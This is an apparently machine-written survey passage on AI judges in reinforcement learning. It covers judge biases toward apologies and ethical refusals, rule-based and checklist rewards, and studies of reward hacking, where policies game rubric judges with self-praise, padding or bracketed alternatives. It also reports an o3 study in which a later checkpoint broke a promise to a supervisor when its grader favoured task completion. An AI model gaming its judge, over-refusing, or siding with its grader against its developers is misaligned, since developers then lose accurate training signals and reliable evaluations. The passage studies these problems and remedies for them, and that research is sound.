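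Changing a judge's instructions alters its verdicts beyond the noise between reruns. In Yorke's study, a version that asked for a verdict without reasoning and left out several other directions changed 28.2 percentage points more outcomes than a simple rerun, and the overall score fell by about four points. A version that told the judge to prioritise accuracy changed 6.7 points more outcomes than a rerun but left the overall score almost unchanged. A stable average can therefore hide a real change in what the judge rewards, which matters because a policy trains on the individual verdicts.

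A judge that repeats its verdicts is not necessarily reliable, since it can give the same wrong score three times. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures consistency and reliability separately. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) adds that a forced choice can make two nearly equal replies look different in quality. Averaging repeated verdicts fixes this but requires extra calls. Reading the judge's probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did, gives some of the same benefit from one call.

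In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined to give a verdict on a quarter of the items it had to rate for relevance, while another declined none. Judges tend to decline on sensitive subjects, so a training program that drops these cases will teach the policy least about those subjects.

### Judging harmlessness

AI judges show larger problems in safety tests, and some of these problems are likely to make a policy more evasive, a behaviour that Anthropic spent much of 2022 trying to remove.

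#### Apologies

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took replies to prompts on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm, and made a copy of each with an apology added at the start. One copy begins "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this", but then supplies the requested conspiracy tweets. The two versions are equally harmful, so the right verdict is a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always rated the apologetic version safer, with a net preference of 97 points out of 100. The figure was 83 for GPT-4o and 67 for Claude 3 Haiku. Command R Plus was almost perfect, while the smaller Command R favored the version without the apology by 49 points.

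Because the two versions differed only in the apology, these numbers show how consistently it sways the judge, not how much it counts against other differences between replies. A more realistic test compared two models, with the apology added to every reply from one of them. This changed the win rate by up to 15 points, which is still more than the gap between many competing models. Making replies longer without changing their meaning changed it by less than 2.5 points. Online feedback may resemble the first test more than the second, since the judge often compares two similar replies from the same policy.

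The judges agreed with the majority of three trained annotators on 62–71% of pairs, and on fewer than 60% of pairs about self-harm. The annotators had much more detailed guidance than the judges, which explains some of the disagreement. Judges that agreed more often with people were not more resistant to apologies.

These models date from 2024, but *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a similar error. When asked in Telugu how to run a deepfake advertising campaign without the spokesperson's permission, a model gave step-by-step instructions and added a short section on ethics. The judge accepted the answer because it discussed ethics.

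#### Refusals

ALT's judge learned from examples in its prompt to call some refusals helpful, but AI judges tend to favour some refusals even without such examples. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that AI judges rated refusals on ethical grounds significantly more favourably than human users did. It found no such gap for technical refusals, such as a model explaining that it lacks live data. The gap is not purely an error by the judges, because a user may dislike a refusal that protects somebody else. But a policy trained on the judges' ratings alone would refuse more often than its users want.

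Judges that look only for harmful content may overlook the downsides of refusing. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) asked four judges whether replies were biased. Two flagged most replies of any kind, which made them useless for this purpose. The other two, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, could tell replies apart but flagged few refusals as biased (9–14% for Llama 3.1 and at most 2% for Mistral). A judge that sees one reply at a time also can't tell whether a model refuses questions about one group of people more often than questions about another.

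Recognising a refusal is much easier than deciding whether it was right. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three judges agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had refused to translate or summarise a text, with a kappa of about 0.98. They agreed well on whether it had added a disclaimer (0.75–0.80), but so poorly on quality that the researchers dropped that measure. Even on refusals, errors can fall mostly in one direction. When *PowerBench* compared two judges on 2,880 replies, they disagreed on only 151, but in 133 of those the same judge labelled the reply a refusal. A sensible remedy is to ask about refusal separately and subtract the result from the reward on ordinary prompts, as Lee, Moon and colleagues did with Jev.

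#### Advice, languages and cultures

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges the same replies from GPT-4o mini. Some replies concerned violence and crime. Others gave advice in regulated fields such as finance, or made decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. The table shows how well the judges agreed in English, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa for more than two judges, with raw agreement in brackets.

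| Question to the judge | Violence and crime | Advice and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 0.90 (95%) | 0.40 (99.8%) |
| Is the reply helpful? | 0.78 (90%) | 0.19 (90%) |
| Is it safe? | 0.60 (92%) | −0.04 (74%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.52 (81%) | 0.13 (82%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.03 (54%) | 0.19 (85%) |

The judges' raw agreement on the safety of advice was 74%, which is no better than chance. Much of this disagreement reflects different standards. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not advise on regulated matters, and it applied this standard fairly consistently across translations and rewordings. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right. A developer who picks a judge without testing it also adopts its standard for financial advice, probably without knowing it.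 Writing the intended standard into the prompt seems the obvious first remedy.

Judges were also better at detecting what a reply contains than what it lacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated an English reply safe although it had no warning, then rated the Hindi translation unsafe because the warning was missing.

Agreement tends to be lower in languages with less training data. On violence and crime, the alpha for safety was 0.60 in English and 0.42 in Telugu. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews similar findings. In one study, judges agreed with people fairly well when comparing two replies but much less when scoring single replies, especially in Bengali and Odia. The judges still ranked whole models much as people did, so their errors mattered less for choosing between models than they would for training one.

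*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that the best safety judge in one language was not always the best in another, and that a model's knowledge test scores in a language did not predict how well it judged safety there. To choose a judge, developers therefore need a sample of human labels in each language the assistant will use.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Measured result | Cost |
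|---|---|---|
| Average both orders | Cancels a constant preference for a position | Twice the calls |
| Written reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people rose from 58.0% to 65.2% | Longer outputs |
| Reasoning, a list of criteria and both orders | Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 63.5% to 71.0%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 58.0% to 69.5% | Two calls with reasoning |
| Three judges with opposing biases | Less swayed by apologies and order, but not immune | Three judges |
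| Train the judge on biased examples | Correct verdicts overturned by bias fell from 26.9% to 10.8% | A new training stage |

In Soumik's study, the combined prompt gave the best results on ordinary conversations. It cost about $0.001 per pair with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4. At these prices, the approximately 256,000 pairs that Guo and colleagues' judge compared before the policy visibly changed would cost roughly $260 with Gemini or $3,800 with Claude. The prompt made no reliable difference for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar's misleading pairs from 66.5% to 53.5%. Reasoning alone was safer because it didn't make any of the five judges worse, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. But in direct RLAIF, reasoning would spoil the average score that serves as the reward.

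#### Panels of judges

A panel helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If $m$ judges each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between any two is $\rho$, their average has the variance

$$\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{m}.$$

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three judges reduces the variance by a third, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half. Most judges favor markdown, so voting won't remove that bias. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got their best results with three judges, chosen partly because they had opposing order biases. This panel was less biased than single judges or larger panels, but apologies and order still affected its decisions.

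Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to remove the shared errors statistically. The version for numerical scores works from the precision matrix, the inverse of the matrix that records how the judges' scores vary together. It splits this matrix into

$$\Theta=S-L,$$

where $S$ captures direct links between particular judges and $L$ captures hidden factors that affect many judges at once. One hidden factor is real quality, and others might be length or style. CARE takes the strongest factor to be quality and gives more weight to the judges that follow it most closely. Across 12 public benchmarks, it reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores.

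CARE's weak point is its assumption that the strongest factor is quality. If every judge on the panel strongly favors the same style, CARE may measure that preference instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to check which factor represents quality, so the method doesn't entirely eliminate human labels.

#### Training the judge against its biases

Zhou and colleagues trained the judge itself. They had GPT-4o write replies that contained subtle errors but also had a tempting feature, such as a confident tone, and trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to prefer the better reply. Bias then overturned 10.8% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20.7% after the same training without these examples. Its accuracy on four general benchmarks was 0.7 to 3.7 points lower than without them. The examples worked about as well on reward models, cutting the rate for one based on Llama-3.1-8B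 from 31.2% to 9.3%. The remedy therefore gives prompted judges no advantage over reward models, and it brings back the training stage that developers hoped to avoid.

The trained judge may also have overcorrected. Its accuracy rose from 72.1% on the original pairs to 77.4% after the researchers added the misleading features, which should have made the task harder. In most of these tests, the worse reply has the added feature, so a judge can score well by treating confidence or good formatting as a sign of a bad answer. A policy trained against such a judge might learn to hedge and to avoid useful lists. Putting the same features on the better reply half the time would show whether the judge has learned to ignore them or penalize them.

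## Checklists, rubrics and models that learn to exploit the judge

A judge that is unreliable about whether a reply is good may still be right about something narrower, such as whether the reply contains an apology. Developers can therefore write down what a reply should and shouldn't contain, have a judge check each point, and combine the answers into a reward. Researchers call such a list a rubric or a checklist. With $K$ criteria, the usual reward is

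$$R=\frac{w_1s_1+w_2s_2+\dots+w_Ks_K}{w_1+w_2+\dots+w_K},$$

where $s_k$ is 1 if the judge finds criterion $k$ satisfied and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight.

Narrow questions make the judge more accurate, but a policy can still exploit the remaining errors and anything the checklist leaves out. In several experiments from 2026, the training score kept rising long after the replies had begun to get worse. Trained reward models have the same problem.

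### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI describe an early version in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They wanted precise control over when and how a model refuses, which human labellers had not given them. When ranking replies about self-harm, for example, some labellers favoured those with a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

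The researchers sorted prompts by the kind of reply they should get: a short refusal, a sympathetic refusal (for users who may harm themselves) or a full answer. They also wrote 21 simple statements about replies, such as "Response contains a short apology". A grader language model answers yes or no to the statements relevant to each kind of prompt. As in direct RLAIF, the reward uses the probability of "yes" instead of the answer itself.

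The total reward for a reply is

$$R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,y)=R_{\mathrm{rm}}(x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where each $\phi_i$ is a probability from the grader and $R_{\mathrm{rm}}$ is the score of an ordinary reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness. The rules therefore supplement a reward model and don't replace it. That reward model gave similar scores to perfect refusals, clumsy refusals and harmful answers, so the rules had to supply the distinction.

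To set the weights $w_i$, the researchers had a model write four replies to each prompt, from ideal to unacceptable, and minimised

$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,y_{\text{worse}})-R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,y_{\text{better}})\big)$$

over pairs of these replies. The loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. With so few weights, this takes minutes on a laptop. The only human labels for safety were on 518 replies, which the researchers used to improve the grader's prompts.

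#### The rubric for one request

"How to create a bomb" calls for a short refusal. The grader's answers place each reply in one of five classes:

| What the reply does | Class | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Apologises briefly, declines and adds nothing | Ideal | 1 |
| Declines, but also cites a policy, asks for details or recommends professional help | Minimum acceptable style | 1/3 |
| Criticises, insults or threatens the user | Unacceptable | −1/3 |
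| Changes the subject | Illogical | −1/3 |
| Gives unsafe content | Disallowed | −1 |

The weights in the table come from a simpler version, in which the researchers set them by hand. If the grader gives a refusal an 80% chance of being ideal and a 20% chance of being merely acceptable, the rules add $0.8+0.2/3$, or about 0.87. A response with instructions for making a bomb would get −1.

With these weights, only 2.9% of a policy's replies to such requests had the ideal style. Multiplying the weights by ten raised this to 67.5%, and using the fitted weights raised it to 76.7%. The rules have little effect on style unless their weights are large enough relative to the reward model's score.

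In the published sample, both policies refuse, but the one trained only for helpfulness lectures the user about dangerous weapons, while the one trained with rules declines in one sentence. In 2022, Anthropic had hoped for a model that explains its objection, which is nearly the opposite of this brief refusal. A rubric makes the choice between these styles explicit, and a developer who disagrees with OpenAI can rewrite the rubric.

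#### Results

Members of the team rated replies from three policies without knowing which policy had written them:

| Safety training | No unsafe content | No needless refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 combines the first two columns and is low if either is low. The rules avoided most of the needless refusals that human labels caused, but they scored only slightly better than no safety training. They made a bigger difference on 790 unsafe prompts from real users, where the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 rated 85.7% of replies as safe with no safety training, 98.8% with human labels and 95.2% with rules.

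The human labels had already needed fixing because the first policy trained on them refused every safe request in the evaluation. Too few of the labelled examples showed a refusal as a bad reply to a safe request, so the reward model had learned to score refusals almost as highly as answers. Rules avoid this problem because the grader can penalise a needless refusal whenever the policy writes one.

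They also need a large grader. The smallest model classified 43.8% of the statements correctly on average, while the largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, classified 93.6% correctly. Policies trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests. The grader had no safety training, because a model without it labelled forbidden content more precisely. This fits the experience of He and colleagues with Llama-3 judges, which often gave invalid answers about harmful text.

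In one run, Mu and colleagues stopped using the reward model's score on safety-related prompts. F1 fell from 94.1 to 92.7 by the automatic measure. They still used the reward model on ordinary prompts, so the run doesn't show that rules alone can train a helpful assistant.

### A separate checklist for every instruction

OpenAI's rules suit a few known kinds of risk. Ordinary requests are too varied for one list, so Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had a model write a new checklist for each one:

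1. Four small models write replies of varying quality to an instruction.
2. Qwen2.5-72B reads them and writes yes-or-no questions covering the ways a reply could fail, each with a weight from 0 to 100.
3. The policy writes two replies. The same 72-billion-parameter model scores each reply from 0 to 100 on every question, 25 times over, and the researchers average the scores.
4. Where a short program can check a point, such as a required keyword, its result (0 or 100) is averaged with the judge's score.
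5. The weighted average over all questions decides which reply wins. The policy then trains with DPO on the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on instructions from real conversations. They compared it with versions trained on the choices made by two leading reward models, and by the same 72-billion-parameter judge when it gave a single overall score.

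| Source of the preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model, 8B | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

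The checklist did best on InFoBench and FollowBench, which test whether a reply meets detailed requirements. Skywork did better than the checklist on the two benchmarks of general requests, and clearly better on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title overstates the result.

The evidence for checklists over a single overall score is stronger, because the comparison kept the judge and nearly all of its prompt the same. Training on the judge's preferences without the checklist made the policy slightly worse on all four benchmarks. In one example, the judge without a checklist gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and a jumble of several languages, but with a checklist it gave them 95 and 0.

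Checklist scores did much worse than Skywork on RewardBench's safety pairs, picking the better reply 71.4% of the time compared with Skywork's 93.0%. Viswanathan and colleagues say their method isn't a substitute for safety training. Scoring was also slow, taking 92 hours on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs. Using five scores per question reduced this to 40 hours but gave less consistent gains on FollowBench.

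In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a reply instead of the reply itself, which satisfied many of the checklist questions. In response, the researchers added a maximum-weight question to every checklist about whether the reply addresses the request directly and without padding. A policy can refine such tricks over hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, but it has little chance to do so with DPO on a fixed set of pairs.

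### Planting a known bias in the judge

When a judge's scores rise during training, it is hard to tell how much of the rise is real. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the judge's score into true quality, bias and noise, much like the earlier formula for a biased judge:

$$J(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\varepsilon.$$

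Here $B$ combines all of the judge's biases. The researchers define reward hacking as a rise in the average of $B$ while the average of $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ stays flat or falls.

Nobody can observe these parts separately in an ordinary run, so the researchers planted a bias of their own. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the reward

$$J_{\mathrm{biased}}=J_{\mathrm{clean}}+\alpha\,b,$$

where $J_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score from Qwen3.5-27B. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the reply has the planted feature and to 0 if it doesn't. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the reply itself and a fixed format. With $\alpha=0.5$, the policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs:

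| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio measures whether good replies had the feature more or less often than poor ones during the first 60 steps. If 10% of good replies and 20% of poor ones praise themselves, it is $(0.1/0.9)/(0.2/0.8)$, or about 0.44. Within each task, a higher ratio meant earlier hacking. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for quality also reinforces a feature that tends to appear in good replies, but holds back one that tends to appear in poor replies. There were only six runs, but the order stayed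 the same when the researchers changed $\alpha$.

Once hacking had begun, most features spread quickly, but the fixed format spread slowly, probably because it was hard for the policy to produce. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

Training with a judge that favored self-praise could leave the policy worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the policy's score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 with the clean judge but fell to 36.1 with the biased one. On a test of following instructions, training with the biased judge lowered the score from 31.7 to 23.7. Yet the policy trained with that judge scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 10.3 before training, so the damage did not show up on a popular benchmark that uses an AI judge.

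These planted biases are cruder than real ones. Each run had only one, and a bonus of 0.5 is very large because the researchers counted a clean score above 0.5 as success.

#### Finding the start of hacking in the logs

Because the researchers knew roughly when each policy had begun to hack, they could also test ways of detecting the hacking. Their detector is a language-model agent that is given the prompts, rubrics, replies and total scores from training, but not the planted bonus. It compares early and late replies, generates a hypothesis about what changed, writes code to count that feature, and narrows down the step at which the count began to rise sharply.

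The best version missed the reference step by an average of 20 steps over the six runs, or 120 in total. General coding agents given the same logs missed by 198 to 420. Two simpler monitors, which read the replies one step at a time, found no hacking in three of the runs. A single self-congratulating reply may look harmless, and the pattern appears only when a reader compares many steps. Every run contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

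### Which errors a policy finds first

A judge may have many faults that a policy never exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict which fault a policy will exploit first by multiplying how often the policy produces a pattern before training by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one pattern 90% of the time, but the policy produces it once in 10,000 replies. Another pattern that the judge wrongly accepts 30% of the time, but that appears in one reply out of 20, receives over 150 times as many undeserved rewards.

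The experiments used mathematics problems, where some judges accepted an answer that was only a bracket or the words "Thought process:". In the main runs, 12 policies learned to exploit the judge. The product correctly identified the first trick in all 12, while the judge's error rate alone did so in six. Hacking occurred only on hard problems, where a trick is often the only answer in its group to earn a reward and so gets a large boost under GRPO. The researchers had to add the tricks to the policies' training data because the original model almost never used them.

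No one has tested the rule on dialogue, but its reasoning should apply there too, and the result could be worse. A chat model already often writes padding, sympathy and follow-up questions, so it doesn't need to discover them. The ALT policy that answered a request for a prank with condolences and a question may be an example. Before training, a developer could count how often such habits appear in a few thousand of the policy's replies and test whether the judge overrates them.

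### Ordinary judges and incomplete rubrics

Policies also learn to exploit judges that nobody has tampered with. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The stronger judge agreed on 92% of criteria with a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that was not used in training.

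At each checkpoint, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge were rejected by the whole panel. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, so by the end most of the apparent progress was false. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics showed the same pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

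Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when a reply met only half of a criterion, credited claims that the reply never stated, and accepted a related idea in place of the right one.

#### Gaps in the rubric

A better judge doesn't help with what the rubric leaves out. The panel of three models preferred the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts when it compared replies using the medical rubrics. Without a rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%.

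Training had made the replies more complete, by about one point on a seven-point scale, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a reply for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content, so the policy learned to mention more.

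The preference for the untrained policy also comes from AI judges. Length bias is unlikely to explain it, since the panel preferred the shorter replies, but a check by human readers would make the result more convincing.

### Dialogue trained against a small judge

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) found reward hacking in everyday conversation too. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to predict what a person would say next in a two-person chat. An unchanged copy of the model compared each prediction with the person's real words and gave it two scores from 0 to 1, one for similarity in meaning and one for completeness.

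The combined score rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the policy reasoned in writing first. Two people then compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which. The model won 36.5% of these comparisons before training and none after training against the judge, with or without written reasoning. Plain SFT on the real conversations raised the win rate to 47.25%.

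The trained policies wrote long speeches, repeated what the other person had just said, asked needless questions and agreed with everything. Some put several alternative replies in brackets, presumably so that one of them would match. The researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward for suitable length, but other tricks replaced them. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training.

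The researchers had checked the judge beforehand. Its scores on the two qualities they chose correlated with Claude's at above 0.5, and Claude's scores correlated with people's to a similar degree. They had dropped two other qualities on which even Claude agreed poorly with people. A judge can therefore pass a reasonable test on ordinary replies and still fail once a policy starts to optimise against it.

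Imitating casual speech is different from being a helpful assistant, whose replies should often be longer than a friend's. But constant reassurance and needless questions are faults in an assistant too, and Anthropic's early policies had some of these faults.

### Trained reward models fail in the same way

Those early Anthropic policies learned their habits from trained reward models. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that as a policy optimises a reward model's score, its true quality rises, peaks and then falls. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same curve with a rubric and an AI judge in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade Qwen's answers to medical questions. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing to 72%.

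Models can learn to exploit both reward models and language-model judges because each is a fixed, imperfect measure of quality. Correcting a reward model requires new human labels, whereas a developer can edit a judge's instructions in minutes if someone notices the problem.

None of these experiments trains one policy against a reward model and another against a judge for the same length of time and then has people compare the results. In the bias tests by Zhou and colleagues, good reward models were about as robust as strong judges, which gives no reason to expect a large difference.

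### Models that side with their grader

The policies described so far learned particular habits that a judge rewards. A more capable model might learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. A model that follows only its developers' wishes should be more honest after training on the first set, while one that follows the grader should be less honest.

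In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader wants completion | Broke the promise: grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader far more closely. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result, as did tests with harmless choices of coding style. In the coding-style tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader grew during training, while its preferences between other authorities changed little. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tasks raised its average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

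The experiments covered coding and agent tasks, and Højmark and colleagues say the tendency may depend on context. They did not test whether training a chat model against an AI judge has the same effect. If it does, ordinary evaluations could miss the effect, because a model that behaves well whenever it expects to be graded will also do well on the evaluation.

### Defences during training

Using a stronger judge is the best-supported fix. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, it removed most of the false credit and roughly halved the loss of overall quality. But a stronger judge costs more to run on every reply and can't fix an incomplete rubric. Combining several judges should help less, because the weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistakes.

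A strong judge is much cheaper if it only checks the policy occasionally. Claude cost about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, but grading the science evaluation's 368 prompts every 20 steps for 600 steps takes only about 11,000 judgements. The checking judge should come from a different company than the training judge and use different instructions, ideally without the rubric. It can still miss cases where the policy exploits a weakness that both judges share.

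Such checks also show when to stop. Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method that ignores a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no single criterion is a reliable target. These are Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy:

| Criteria used at each step | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
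| All | 67.5 | 50.4 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| About half | 69.8 | 57.4 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

Ignoring half the criteria slowed the decline and required no extra resources, but did not prevent it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have preserved about ten points more than the new method retained late in training, though a developer can combine the two.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write replies, and measure how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric:

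$$\Delta=\text{average of }\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,\text{rubric})\big]\text{ per token}.$$

As the policy learns what the rubric rewards, $\Delta$ rises towards zero. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it didn't show when the panel's score began to fall. $\Delta$ can't reveal a bad rubric, because it measures only how well the policy has learned the one it was given.

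Gandhi and colleagues found that length controls block one way of exploiting the judge but leave the others. Improving the rubric addresses the cause more directly. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training starts, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) favours criteria that a program can check. Adding criteria for errors and padding would be a natural first step for rubrics like the medical ones.

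Mechanical checks should also be able to overrule the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that rewrote a judge's prompt, with no model training involved. The program replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, which made the judge's output unreadable, so the software recorded a default score of 3 each time. The average error against the reference scores then fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, because a constant 3 was closer to the human average than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s. A simple rule that rejects unreadable output would have caught this. Wahi also recommends planting test cases that a system can pass only by cheating, so that a perfect score reveals the cheating.

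Human audits remain the most direct test, and they needn't be large. One hundred comparisons were enough to expose the complete failure of dialogue policies that their judge had scored highly. When the win rate is near 50%, a sample of that size has a standard error of five percentage points, so it would miss a small decline. Four hundred comparisons would halve the error. The auditors should see replies from several points in training, since the last checkpoint may well be worse than an earlier one.
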